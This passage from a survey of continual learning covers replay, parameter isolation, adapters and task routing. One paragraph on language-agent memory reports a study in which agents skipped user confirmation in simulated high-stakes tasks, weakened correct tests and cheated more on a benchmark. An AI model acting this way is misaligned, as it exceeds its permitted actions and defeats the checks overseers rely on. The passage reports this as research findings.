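For larger problems, the permanent part is a neural network, and the transient part is a non-parametric method that works directly on raw observations, much like a memory of specific cases. This version beat competing methods on image-based tasks and on Craftax-Classic, a Minecraft-style survival game. The paper also proves that the two parts converge when each part's estimate is a weighted sum of its own fixed features. The proof assumes that tasks come at random from a fixed set and that the agent can see when the task changes.

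### A fast learner and a meta learner

FAME, the framework in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses two complete learners. The fast learner trains on the current task, and the meta learner stores what the system has learned across all tasks.

When a task arrives, FAME briefly tries three candidates: the previous fast learner, the meta learner and a randomly initialised one. It uses the best of them to guide the start of training. This guards against negative transfer, where earlier learning slows down new learning. In the last stretch of training on each task, FAME saves the states it visits and the actions it takes, about 1% to 2% of that task's data. It then trains the meta learner on the saved data from every task so far.

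Sun and colleagues derive this last step from a definition of forgetting. They measure how far the meta learner's choices, π^M, have moved from those of each task's fast learner, π_i, in the states that the fast learner visited. Added up over k tasks, the measure is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}_i\left[\log \frac{\pi_i}{\pi^M}\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}_i\left[\log \pi_i\right] - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}_i\left[\log \pi^M\right]$$

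The first sum on the right does not depend on the meta learner, so minimising forgetting means maximising the second sum. This amounts to training the meta learner to predict the saved actions with all tasks mixed together, which is interleaved replay.

The FAME experiments used sequences of ten robot-arm tasks. Performance in the table is the average success rate over all the tasks at the end of the sequence. Forward transfer compares learning speed on each task with training from scratch, so 0 means no benefit from earlier tasks.

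| Method | Final performance | Forward transfer | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart for each task | 0.093 | 0 | 0.710 |
| Keep training one network | 0.037 | −0.265 | 0.427 |
| PackNet | 0.491 | −0.194 | 0 |
| FAME (better version) | 0.767 | −0.003 | 0.023 |

PackNet freezes a share of the weights after each task, so it forgets nothing. But it learned new tasks more slowly than a fresh network, and this lowered its performance more than forgetting lowered FAME's. FAME's forward transfer was about zero, meaning that earlier skills did not speed up the learning of later ones. Its advantage on these tasks came from keeping old skills without slowing new learning. On two sequences built from variants of a single Atari game, FAME's forward transfer was 0.68 and 0.63. Continuing to train one network gave 0.53 and 0.65, so most of that benefit came from the similarity of the tasks.

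Sun and colleagues also ran the 2023 permanent and transient design on three small video games that came back in random order. The permanent part scored 0.39 on Breakout, against 14.54 for FAME's meta learner, and zero on the other two games. The test was harsh because the permanent part is meant to be a starting point for further learning, and here it had to play on its own. Still, the result shows how little of a skill a slow average can hold. FAME remembers better, but it requires stored data from every task and knowledge of when each task ends.

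### Two hemispheres

One learner in a pair can be tuned for stability and the other for plasticity. Lu and colleagues' Dual-Arch does this with two networks of different shapes. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (Smith, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2026) uses two "hemispheres" that differ mainly in how they replay. Each hemisphere is a network that both classifies and generates images, with a buffer of 50 stored examples. The left one generates typical images and gives extra practice to older classes. The right one generates more varied images and doesn't favour older classes.

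Training alternates between two phases. While "awake", each hemisphere learns the new classes mixed with its own stored and generated examples. During "sleep", each one trains on the examples that the other has stored and generated, at a tenth of the learning rate. At test time, the system takes the answer of the more confident hemisphere. The table compares final class-incremental accuracy and forgetting, in per cent, with brain-inspired replay, an earlier method that uses one generator:

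| Benchmark | Two hemispheres | One generator | Joint training | Forgetting, two hemispheres | Forgetting, one generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 98.3 | 93.5 | 98.1 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Split Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 84.9 | 74.6 | 88.9 | 10.6 | 30.2 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 29.3 | 27.9 | 51.9 | 25.8 | 52.9 |

The design clearly helps on the clothing images. Removing the sleep phase cut accuracy there from 84.9% to 74.0%. In a separate comparison of generator settings, the best pair of different hemispheres beat the best identical pair by 5.5 points.

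On CIFAR-100, the two-hemisphere system forgot half as much as the single generator, but its final accuracy was only 1.4 points higher. Adding the forgetting back to final accuracy shows that the two-hemisphere system averaged about 53% on each task just after training on it, compared with about 75% for the single generator. Most of the reduction in forgetting therefore came from learning less in the first place. Plain replay of 10,000 stored images reached a final accuracy of 37.6% in the 2022 comparison, well above both systems.

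The two hemispheres also used far more weights on the first two benchmarks, 145 million against 5 million and 11 million for the single generator. Smith and colleagues found that the single generator was better below about 30 million weights, because dividing so few weights leaves two weak networks. At four bytes each, 145 million weights take up 580 megabytes, while the entire MNIST training set, which the system avoids storing, takes up about 47. This kind of memory therefore saves no space here, though it makes sense when a rule forbids keeping the data.

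### Notes that a language agent writes for itself

A language agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out multi-step tasks. Many agents now write notes about their work and later load the relevant ones into the model's input. Unlike designs that add memory layers inside the model, this approach keeps the model's weights frozen, so learning something new cannot overwrite them. A note can still mislead the agent when it doesn't fit the task.

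Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, built a benchmark to find out when such memories help. Its tasks cover coding, online research, and language understanding and reasoning. Some task sequences are designed so that later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones, while others don't guarantee this. Memory designs differed clearly in how well they picked up new skills on the sequences with built-in reuse. On ordinary sequences and on tasks held out from the sequence, memory often brought little gain and sometimes made the agent worse. The memories thus added plasticity but lost some stability, since notes that helped with related work could interfere elsewhere.

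*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes this as relocating the dilemma. An agent that saves records freely adapts quickly, but its store fills with duplicates and contradictions, which then interfere when the agent retrieves notes and builds its prompt. *AGENTCL* alone can't show whether the harm comes from the notes or from their retrieval. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) separates the two in a 12-round series of code repairs. It held fixed the proposed skills and the decisions about which to accept, and changed only which tasks could retrieve a skill. That change determined whether the skill improved or harmed overall performance. Like matching in ART, retrieval can be too loose and bring in the wrong note, or too strict and miss a useful one.

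The agents also share ART's sensitivity to order. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) reran two memory-based methods several times with the tasks shuffled and found that the improvement depended heavily on task order. The default orders in earlier work had often acted as a hidden curriculum, so part of the reported success of such memories may come from a convenient task order.

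Old notes can also become false. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a test in which the facts changed after an agent had stored them. An agent that only added notes scored 0.21, as did one that replaced earlier notes with the latest. Both did worse than an agent with no memory, which scored 0.31.

Some memory designs are weaker on stability and others on plasticity. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) splits an agent's gains into stability, measured on the first example of each new variant of a task, and plasticity, measured as the agent gets feedback within that variant. Among agents running Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, one that kept a notepad was the most stable but adapted less well to new information. An agent that kept its past experience in the prompt adapted faster, as did the coding agent Claude Code. A single score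 can hide these differences, as it can for networks.

Even accurate notes from harmless sessions can lead agents to misbehave later. In *The Memory Trap*, Lampinen (2026) compared six leading models with and without memory. After users had asked agents to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, the agents also skipped it in simulated high-stakes tasks. Notes from legitimate repairs of outdated software tests led agents to weaken correct tests and to cheat more on a benchmark that measures cheating. Among Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models, cheating increased more in the stronger models. Lampinen traced these failures both to agents writing overly broad notes and to how they later acted on them.

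## What do frozen and added modules buy, and what do they cost?

Parameter isolation keeps old knowledge inside the network by giving each task its own weights, either in a new module or in a reserved part of an existing one, and freezing them before the next task begins. A frozen module returns exactly the same output for the same input, however many tasks follow.

Freezing a module preserves its old outputs only if its inputs stay the same. For example, if a frozen module doubles its input, and an earlier layer that is still training changes that input from 1 to 1.5, the output moves from 2 to 3. Batch normalisation, which many image networks use, can also change the outputs. It rescales signals with running averages of the data, and new data shifts those averages even when every weight is frozen, so a careful design freezes the averages too.

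### A new column for every task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, gave each task a complete new network, which they call a column. The first column learns the first task and then freezes. The second starts from random weights, and each of its layers after the first also reads the signals from the layer below in the first column. The third column reads from both earlier ones, and so on. The signals in layer i of column k are

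$$z_{k,i} = f\left(W_{k,i}\, z_{k,i-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} U_{k,j,i}\, z_{j,i-1}\right)$$

where W holds the column's own weights, U holds the sideways connections from an older column j, and f sets negative values to zero. Training changes only the newest column's W and U. Nothing flows back into the older columns, so their behaviour cannot change. If an old feature is useless for the new task, training can shrink its connection towards zero.

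Rusu and colleagues tested this on variants of the video game Pong, on other Atari games and on 3D mazes. Their transfer score compares an agent's average score during training with that of a single network trained only on the target game, which counts as 100. The table gives the mean and then the median:

| Method | Pong variants | Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain an old network on the new game | 181 / 160 | 133 / 110 | 235 / 112 |
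| Two columns | 209 / 169 | 132 / 112 | 491 / 115 |
| Two columns, the first with random weights | 134 / 131 | 96 / 95 | 185 / 108 |

On a typical game, adding a column helped about as much as retraining the old network. The high mean on the mazes must come from a few very large gains, because the median is only 115. The main advantage of adding a column is that it keeps the old skill, which retraining destroys. The control in the last row still scored above 100 on the Pong variants and the mazes, so part of the gain there did not come from earlier learning. On Atari, transfer was positive for 8 of 12 target games and negative for two. Networks that relied entirely on old visual features did worst, and those that combined old and new features did best.

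The drawback is that the network's size grows roughly with the square of the number of columns. K columns have K(K − 1)/2 sets of sideways connections, one for each pair, so ten columns have 45 sets and twenty have 190. In the plain design, each set is nearly as large as a column, because only the first layer has no sideways connections. Ten columns therefore need about as much space as 55 separate networks, and twenty need as much as 210.

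Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato (2020), in *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors*, compared a progressive network with ten separate networks on the ten tasks of Split CIFAR-100. The progressive network took up 133.8 megabytes, 5.5 times as much as the separate networks, and was less accurate, at 78% against 82%. On these tasks, then, the sideways connections used much more memory without improving accuracy. Rusu and colleagues compress the old columns' signals before passing them to the new column, but the compressing matrices also grow with every column. They found that each added column used a smaller share of its capacity, so much of the growth may be avoidable.

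Sodhani and colleagues describe a more compact variant, Progress & Compress, which Schwarz and colleagues published in 2018. Its size stays fixed because it keeps only two networks, an active column and a knowledge base. The column learns each new task with help from the knowledge base, and then the system transfers what the column learned into the knowledge base and reuses the column. The knowledge base therefore has to learn one task after another, so it needs its own protection against forgetting.

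### Packing tasks into one network

*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) fits several tasks into a network of fixed size. After training on the first task, it sets the smallest weights in each layer to zero, usually half or three quarters of the layer's weights. It briefly retrains the remaining weights to recover the lost accuracy, then freezes them. Next, it trains the zeroed weights on the second task, using the frozen weights as well. It prunes the newly trained weights in the same way, freezes those that remain, and trains the pruned ones on the third task.

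To run an old task, the system switches off every weight that a later task added. The only extra information it has to store is the number of the task that first used each weight. For four tasks, this adds 2 bits per weight to the usual 32. Mallya and Lazebnik also freeze the batch-normalisation averages after the first task.

PackNet started with VGG-16, an image network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and added three tasks: recognising bird species, car models and kinds of flowers. The packed network took up 595 megabytes, against 2,173 for four separate networks. Pruning three quarters of the weights raised the ImageNet error from 28.4% to 30.9% before any new task was added, and the error stayed fixed after that. On cars, PackNet's error was 15.8%, close to the 14.0% of a network trained only on cars. The old features were far from enough by themselves for this task, as a new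 output layer on top of entirely frozen features had an error of 56.4%.

Later tasks have fewer free weights to train. Pruning freed half the weights after ImageNet and three quarters of those trained on each later task, which left 67 million free weights for the first added task, about 50 million for the second and 37 million for the third. The error on car classification was 16.0% when it was the first task added, 18.3% when it was second and 19.9% when it was third. Mallya and Lazebnik therefore suggest adding the hardest or least related task first, which requires knowing the tasks in advance.

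If every task keeps half of the free weights, the fifth task starts with 6.25% of the network, and the twentieth starts with about 256 of VGG-16's 134 million weights. If every task keeps only a quarter, the fifth starts with 32% and the twentieth with 0.4%. How soon accuracy suffers depends on how many weights each task needs. In one test where a new task kept only 5% of VGG-16's weights, error rose by about 2 percentage points on cars and by less on birds and flowers. A strong starting network can therefore make the capacity last for many tasks. But every new task also has to use all the frozen weights, whether they suit it or not. This constraint, together with the shrinking supply of free weights, may explain why PackNet learned robot tasks more slowly than a fresh network in the comparison with FAME.

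Waiting until after training to choose which weights to protect, as PackNet does, avoids the problem that the set of important weights changes during training. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) measured this change during fine-tuning by comparing the first set of important weights with the current one. The overlap, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one, fell below 50% by the end of training. If the two sets are the same size, more than a third of the original weights had dropped out. The set changed most in the layers near the output.

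### Learning which units to use

PackNet fixes each task's share by a rule. Hard attention to the task (HAT), which Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, introduced, learns it by gradient descent. Every task has one adjustable number e for each unit in the network, and HAT multiplies the unit's output by

$$a = \sigma(s\,e)$$

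where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With s = 400, a unit with e = 0.05 is almost fully on, and one with e = −0.05 is almost fully off. A hard switch would give gradient descent nothing to follow, so HAT starts each pass through the data with s near zero, where every unit is about half on, and raises it gradually.

After each task, HAT records the highest value of a that each unit has had so far. When training on the next task, it multiplies the gradient of the weight between units i and j by

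$$1 - \min(a_i, a_j)$$

A weight is frozen only if earlier tasks use the units at both ends. A weight between a used unit and a free one can change safely, because the old tasks' masks switch the free unit off. If earlier tasks use 60% of the units in two neighbouring layers, only 36% of the weights between them are frozen.

HAT also adds a penalty to the loss for each unit a task uses that no earlier task has used. Reusing a unit adds no penalty, so training favours sharing wherever old features are good enough.

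Serrà and colleagues trained networks of equal total size on eight image datasets in random order. On their scale, 0 matches joint training and −1 is guessing. HAT scored −0.06, progressive networks −0.11 and EWC −0.25. Progressive networks cannot forget, so their shortfall came entirely from learning less. They learned less because the fixed number of weights was divided among eight columns, which left each column small.

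HAT did not run out of free weights over eight tasks, but it can on longer sequences. Wang, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *AdaHAT*, ran it on 50 pixel-shuffled versions of the handwritten digits, using a small network. Its average accuracy held up until about the eighth task and then fell steeply, because almost no free weights remained. They set the penalty for using new units to 0.1, the lowest value Serrà and colleagues recommend, so a higher penalty would probably have delayed the drop.

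Their own method, AdaHAT, lets frozen weights move very slightly. It multiplies a claimed weight's gradient by

$$\frac{r}{n + r}$$

where n is roughly the number of earlier tasks that use the weight, and r is a tiny number that rises as new tasks claim fewer unused units. When these run out, the gradient of a weight that one task uses shrinks to about a hundred-thousandth of its size, and that of a weight that ten tasks use shrinks to a millionth. On 20 tasks, average accuracy rose from 67.6% to 79.9%. HAT forgot almost nothing but scored 30.5 points below a fresh network on new tasks. AdaHAT forgot 14.7 points and scored only 2.5 below a fresh network. Once the space runs out, some forgetting can be the better bargain.

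In the same study, on Split CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, HAT lost 46 points on old tasks despite the guarantee that its masks would protect those tasks. A likely cause is the running averages in ResNet-18's batch normalisation, which HAT's gradient rule does not protect.

### Masks over random weights

PackNet and HAT run out of capacity because each task reserves some of the weights. *Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) introduced SupSup, a method that lets tasks share weights without reserving them. SupSup fixes the network's weights at random values and learns a mask for each task that keeps some connections and removes the rest.

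The two tasks from the earlier examples show how this can work. One requires an output of 2 on the input (1, 1), and the other requires 0 on (1, 0). Suppose each input unit has two frozen connections, with weights 1 and −1. A mask that keeps only the positive connections solves the first task. A mask that removes both connections from the first input unit solves the second. Both masks can use the same connections because neither changes their weights.

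A network with n connections has 2ⁿ possible masks, so it never fills up the way PackNet does, and only the list of masks grows. The weights take up almost no space, because a program can regenerate them from their random seed.

Wortsman and colleagues divided ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten classes and told the system which task each image came from. Using a separate network for each task gave an average accuracy of 92.6% and took up 10.2 gigabytes. SupSup, which learns a mask for each task, reached 88.7% in 101 megabytes, about the size of a single network, and 89.6% in 195 megabytes. It lost three or four points of accuracy but used 50 to 100 times less storage. Starting each new mask from the average of the earlier ones improved accuracy, so masks can also transfer some knowledge between tasks.

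### What frozen modules give up

Freezing old modules protects them from damage by new learning, but also prevents new learning from improving them. Veniat and colleagues' CTrL benchmark shows this loss. It draws on seven image datasets, and most of its task sequences place unrelated tasks between two closely related ones. In one sequence, the first task is to classify photographs with 400 training images, and the last is the same task with 4,000. With frozen modules, accuracy on the first task stayed at 37%, even after the system had learned to do the same task with 72% accuracy.

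Separate networks also don't reuse earlier learning. If the 4,000 images come first and the 400 come last, a separate network trained from scratch on the last task reaches 36%, while the first task's network already scores 72%.

To avoid learning similar tasks twice, Veniat and colleagues built each task's network as a path through seven modules, any of which could come from an earlier task. The difficulty is the search. With ten versions of every module there are ten million paths, and the number grows with each new task. Their method, MNTDP, cuts this down in four steps:

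1. It runs the new task's images through each old path and checks how well the resulting features separate the new classes.
2. It takes the best old path and considers only seven candidates, which keep different numbers of its modules, counting from the input, and replace the rest with new ones.
3. It trains the new modules in each candidate, leaves the old ones frozen, and picks the candidate that does best on held-out images.
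4. It stores the winner's new modules and discards the others.

The table shows accuracy on the last task of each sequence, in per cent:

| How the last task relates to the first | Separate networks | Progressive network | MNTDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, a tenth of the data | 36 | 65 | 72 |
| Same task, ten times the data | 71 | 54 | 72 |
| Same images, shuffled labels, a tenth of the data | 37 | 62 | 70 |
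| Same digits, new background colours, 50 images | 60 | 70 | 62 |
| No related task | 71 | 56 | 70 |

MNTDP reused old modules when they helped and otherwise did about as well as a fresh network. The progressive network did worse when the old tasks were irrelevant, because its new column was connected to the columns for all of them. MNTDP is weak on the sequence in which the background colours changed. The solution there is to replace the first module and keep the rest, and a method that did this scored 95%. MNTDP's search excludes this option because it can only keep modules starting from the input end.

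A longer sequence had 100 tasks of five classes, many with only 25 training images. MNTDP averaged 75% accuracy, against 57% for separate networks, and took up 102 megabytes instead of 244. It used about seven times as much computation because it trained seven candidates per task. HAT scored 24%, or 32% with a wider network. A progressive network for 100 tasks would need 4,950 sets of sideways connections. The results include only methods that did not run out of memory, and progressive networks are not among them.

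These gains depend on the tasks having something in common. On Split CIFAR-100 and on digits with shuffled pixels, MNTDP shared no modules between tasks, so it became a set of separate networks. Benchmarks like these cannot show whether a method reuses knowledge well.

*Continual Learning via Local Module Composition* (Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2021) handled changed inputs by training a new early module until its output resembled the inputs that the later, frozen modules were trained on. On the sequence with new background colours, the method averaged 69.5% over all tasks, against 67.9% for MNTDP, but it kept 20 modules to MNTDP's 16. It also didn't need to be given the task's identity at test time. On sequences of 30 and 100 tasks, it added far fewer modules than MNTDP but was less accurate, because choosing the right module became harder as the number of candidates grew.

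### Small adapters on a large frozen base

Many current systems avoid the search by sharing one large pretrained network among all tasks. They freeze it and give each task a small adapter. The most common kind in language models is the LoRA adapter, short for low-rank adaptation. If a frozen layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the adapted layer computes

$$y = Wx + B(Ax)$$

A turns the input into a short list of numbers, and B expands the list back to full size. B usually starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, meaning the short list has eight numbers, the adapter contains 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many.

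A rank-8 adapter can respond to only eight directions in the layer's input, so it cannot make the broader change that some tasks need. Raising the rank helps, but the adapter's size grows in proportion.

The table compares how the designs grow. The PackNet columns show how much of the network is still free when a task arrives, and the last column adds up rank-8 adapters for every task so far, as a share of the frozen matrix:

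| Task number | Sideways sets in a progressive network | PackNet, each task keeps half | PackNet, each task keeps a quarter | LoRA adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 75% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 10 | 6.25% | 32% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.2% | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 190 | 0.0002% | 0.4% | 7.8% |

The total number of adapter parameters grows only in proportion to the number of tasks, because adapters have no connections to one another. For the same reason, a new adapter cannot use what earlier ones learned. Tasks share only the base, which the designer chose before the first task.

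Kavitha, Zafar and colleagues (2026) applied a similar kind of adapter to chest X-rays in *CARL-CXR*. They froze a large image network and trained one adapter and one classifier for each of two hospital datasets. The additions came to 2.3 megabytes, or 0.08% of the base network's size. After the system learned the second dataset, its score on the first fell from 0.752 to 0.740, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first adapter and its classifier were frozen, so the loss presumably came from the component that picks an adapter for each image. The test had only two tasks, so it gives little evidence about long sequences.

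*Modular Continual Learning via Zero-Leakage Reconstruction Routing and Autonomous Task Discovery* (Kermiche, 2026) uses LoRA adapters as permanent storage. A larger teacher model learns each new task while an adapter trains alongside it to copy its output probabilities. When the task ends, the system freezes the adapter and deletes the data, and the teacher moves on to the next task and may forget the old one. The layers below the adapters stay frozen, so each adapter keeps receiving the kind of input it was trained on.

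### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer holds several modules side by side. A router scores them for each input, or for each word or piece of a word in a language model, and only the highest-scoring experts run. The layer's output is their weighted sum:

$$y = \sum_{m \in S(x)} w_m(x)\, f_m(x)$$

Here S(x) is the set of chosen experts, f_m is what expert m computes, and the weights w_m come from the router's scores and add up to 1. A layer with eight experts that uses two for each input stores all eight but does only a quarter of the computation of running them all.

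A mixture-of-experts layer saves computation by sending each input to only a few experts, but this routing alone does not isolate parameters. In ordinary training, each input updates the router and the experts it uses, so new data can overwrite old knowledge. The layer becomes a form of parameter isolation only if the designer freezes the old experts and adds new ones.

Even then, the guarantee covers each expert, not the whole layer. Suppose an old task used one expert with a weight of 1. If the router gives a new expert the same score, the old expert's weight falls to 0.5, and the layer's output changes even though the old expert has not. Kermiche argues that a shared router can also suffer catastrophic forgetting, because training on new tasks shifts its decisions about old ones.

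## How does the system know which module to use?

Once every module is frozen, performance on an old task can get worse only if the router puts weight on the wrong module or the modules it blends interfere with one another, as *Latent-LoRA* (2026) notes. Parameter isolation therefore turns forgetting into a problem of recognition, because the skill is still stored and the system has to identify when to use it.

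### Splitting the problem in two

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, analysed the class-incremental setting. If class j belongs to task k, the probability that the system gives to j for an input x is

$$P(j \mid x) = P(j \mid x, k)\; P(k \mid x)$$

Here P(j | x, k) is the within-task probability, which the system assigns to class j given task k, and P(k | x) is the probability it assigns to task k.

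The equation assumes that tasks do not overlap, so each input belongs to exactly one task and one class within it. If an input could belong to two tasks, the right-hand side would need a term for each. When a class such as "dog" reappears in a later dataset, Kim and colleagues treat the new pictures as extra data for the old task.

Suppose a module gives the right class a probability of 0.95, but the router gives the right task only 0.497. Their product is about 0.47. Perfecting the module would raise the product only to 0.497, while raising the router's probability to 0.95 would bring it to 0.90.

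Kim and colleagues measure performance by the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the total loss is the within-task loss plus the task-identification loss. In the example, that is 0.05 + 0.70 = 0.75. This implies their theorem that if the within-task loss is at most ε and the task-identification loss is at most δ, the total is at most ε + δ. Conversely, if the total is at most η, each part is also at most η, because neither loss can be negative.

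Kim and colleagues' theorem applies to any classifier, even one without a router, because adding up its probabilities for a task's classes gives an implicit probability for the task. No system can therefore do well in the class-incremental setting without recognising tasks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show how to train a system to do this.

They also ran HAT, which learns which units each task uses, on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. It scored 84.0% when told the task and 41.1% when not. If HAT misclassified every image it assigned to the wrong task, it must have found the right task only about half the time.

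### One detector per task

A system can identify which task an input belongs to by giving each task a detector that estimates whether the input is one of its own. Dividing each detector's output by the sum of all the outputs gives task probabilities. Detecting inputs unlike the training data is an established field called out-of-distribution detection. Kim and colleagues proved that good detection implies good task identification, and vice versa.

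Small errors add up as the number of tasks grows. Suppose the right detector always outputs 0.95 and every other detector outputs 0.05. If the outputs are divided by their sum to give probabilities, the right task gets 0.95 with two tasks, 0.95/1.40 = 0.68 with ten, and only 0.37 with 34. It still ranks first, so a router that uses only the top module would choose correctly, but a router that blends modules in these proportions would give the right one only 37% of the weight with 34 tasks.

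When Kim and colleagues trained each HAT task with a stronger detection method, accuracy with the task unknown rose from 41.1% to 63.3%. Part of the gain came from better classification within tasks, since accuracy with the task known also rose, from 84.0% to 92.0%.

### How routers recognise a task

Most recent routers pass the input through a frozen pretrained network and use its features, the list of numbers it outputs. Because the network never changes, statistics the system stored for an old task remain valid.

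A prototype router stores the average features of each task and picks the task whose average is most similar to the input's features. It can work with very little data. In *CoDe-LoRA* (2026), which routes among adapters in language models, routing accuracy levelled off at about ten samples per task. But a single average describes a varied task badly. Suppose there is one feature, and half of task A's inputs have the value 0 and half have 10, so their average is 5. If task B's inputs all have the value 6, an input from A with the value 10 is closer to B's average, and the router picks B. Storing two prototypes for A, at 0 and 10, solves the problem.

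A Gaussian router also stores how widely the features spread, and picks the task under which the input is most probable. Heidari, Veasey and Tepper (2026), in *The Geometry Is the Memory*, model each class as a bell-shaped cloud, with the same spread for all classes, and average over the classes in a task. The class averages for a task take up a little over 1% as much space as its adapter. They also proved a bound on how often the router misses task i:

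$$\text{error}_i \le \sum_{j \ne i} \text{overlap}(p_i, p_j) + \delta_i$$

The overlap is the area that the fitted distributions of two tasks share, and δᵢ measures how badly the fitted distribution describes the real data. Two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 2 apart share about 32% of their area, but the router picks the wrong one 16% of the time. Every new task adds another term to the sum, so an old task can become harder to recognise even though its data has not changed.

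A high probability under one task can also be misleading by itself. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two bell curves centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A detector that uses only the wide curve rates an input of 0 as more typical than an input of 1. But 0 is ten times more probable under the narrow curve, and 1 is almost impossible under it, so 1 is the stronger evidence for the wide curve. A router should therefore compare an input's probability under each task with its probability under the others.

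Lin and colleagues estimate the competitors from stored examples. Adding this comparison to HAT on a pretrained network raised average accuracy over five class-incremental tests from 63.4% to 71.3%. Combining it with the network's own class scores raised accuracy to 76.2%, compared with 81.3% for joint training.

Other routers use reconstruction error. Each task has an autoencoder, a small network that compresses the features into fewer numbers and then rebuilds them. An autoencoder that has trained on one task rebuilds that task's features well and others badly, so the router picks the task with the smallest error:

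$$\hat{k} = \arg\min_j \left\| f_j(z) - z \right\|^2$$

where z stands for the features and f_j for the autoencoder of task j. Later training cannot overwrite an earlier autoencoder, and this is why Kermiche prefers the design to a shared router. But each autoencoder trains without seeing the other tasks, so nothing ensures that their errors are on the same scale.

Not every shared router forgets, however. Yi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Saturation*, adapted a classifier called RanPAC to choose among modules. It multiplies the features by a fixed random matrix, sets negative results to zero, and fits a linear classifier whose classes are the tasks. If h is the resulting row of numbers for one example and y marks its task, the best weights have an exact formula:

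$$W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} Q, \qquad G = \sum h^{\top} h, \quad Q = \sum h^{\top} y$$

The constant λ keeps the weights from growing too large. G and Q are sums over examples, so a new task only adds to them. The weights are the same as if the system had fitted all the tasks together, whatever order the tasks arrived in. Kermiche's warning therefore applies to routers that learn by gradient descent, but not to this one.

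In their basic form, these routers pick the best match among the known tasks, even for an input that belongs to none of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) tests for this by treating images from the next task as unknown until the system has learned that task. One remedy, from *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (2026), is a threshold on each autoencoder's error. If an input's error exceeds the threshold for every autoencoder, the system uses a general base adapter.

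### When the wording gives the task away

Yi and colleagues studied systems that add one adapter per task to a model that answers questions about images. Earlier benchmarks for these systems had between 4 and 10 tasks, and the wording of a question often revealed which dataset it came from. For example, the field "Reference OCR token:" might appear in only one dataset. On a six-task benchmark, a system called SAME matched 99.76% of inputs to the right adapter, with a router that gave the text 80% of the weight. High accuracy on such a benchmark is therefore little evidence of good routing.

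Yi and colleagues' own benchmark, FLEX, has 34 tasks. It groups datasets with similar questions and answers, such as 20 sets of short-answer questions, and puts the wording into common templates. SAME's matching accuracy fell to 75.3% on FLEX. Matching became easy again when Yi and colleagues put distinctive endings back into the questions, so the number of tasks was not the only cause of the fall.

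They then replaced the routers of four systems and left the adapters as they were. The table gives the best result for each system. Matching is the share of inputs for which the right adapter had the most weight, and the score averages each task's own measure of quality:

| System | Matching, original router | Matching, best new router | Score, original router | Score, best new router | Score, always the right adapter |
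|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCO | 64.0 | 80.2 | 50.3 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| SAME | 75.3 | 86.4 | 50.2 | 54.2 | 58.2 |
| PureLoRA | 83.8 | 87.7 | 54.6 | 56.1 | 60.0 |
| HiDe-LLaVA | 79.7 | 86.3 | 44.4 | 44.7 | 45.3 |

DISCO gained the most, 16.3 points in matching and 4.6 in score. Its original router used only the text, while the best replacement also used the image, which probably explains much of the gain. The best text-only replacement reached 70.4%.

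With their original routers, DISCO, SAME and PureLoRA scored 5 to 10 points lower than when they always used the right adapter. The new routers recovered 28% to 50% of this loss.

Some of the remaining loss came from blending. PureLoRA ranked the right adapter first for 83.8% of inputs but gave it only 60.8% of the weight on average. Its router turns similarities s into weights proportional to

$$e^{\tau s}$$

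where the scale τ controls how strongly the best match dominates. If two adapters have similarities of 0.80 and 0.75, a scale of 28 gives the better match 80% of the weight, and a scale of 80 gives it 98%. Raising the scale from 28 to 80 improved PureLoRA's score from 54.6 to 56.3 without changing which adapter ranked first. Using only the top adapter was worse, at 54.3, so some blending helped. A small weight on other adapters can limit the damage from a wrong choice, and it can also add something useful from a related task.

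### What a wrong module costs

Whether a wrong choice matters depends on what the system can still do after making it. Let r be the share of inputs that reach the right module, a the accuracy on those inputs, and b the accuracy on the rest. Then

$$\text{final accuracy} = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

Let a be the fraction of correctly routed inputs that the system gets right, and b the same fraction for misrouted inputs. If a and b stay the same, each extra point of routing accuracy adds a − b points of final accuracy. When b is zero, the system gets every misrouted input wrong.

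When the router's choice also limits the possible answers, a wrong choice guarantees a wrong answer. *Distribution-Conditioned Task Routing for Class-Incremental Learning* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied image networks with a separate output layer, or head, for each task. The system takes its answer from the head with the highest score, so if the wrong head wins, the right class isn't among the options. Telling the system which task each image came from corrected about 80% of its errors, on average across five datasets.

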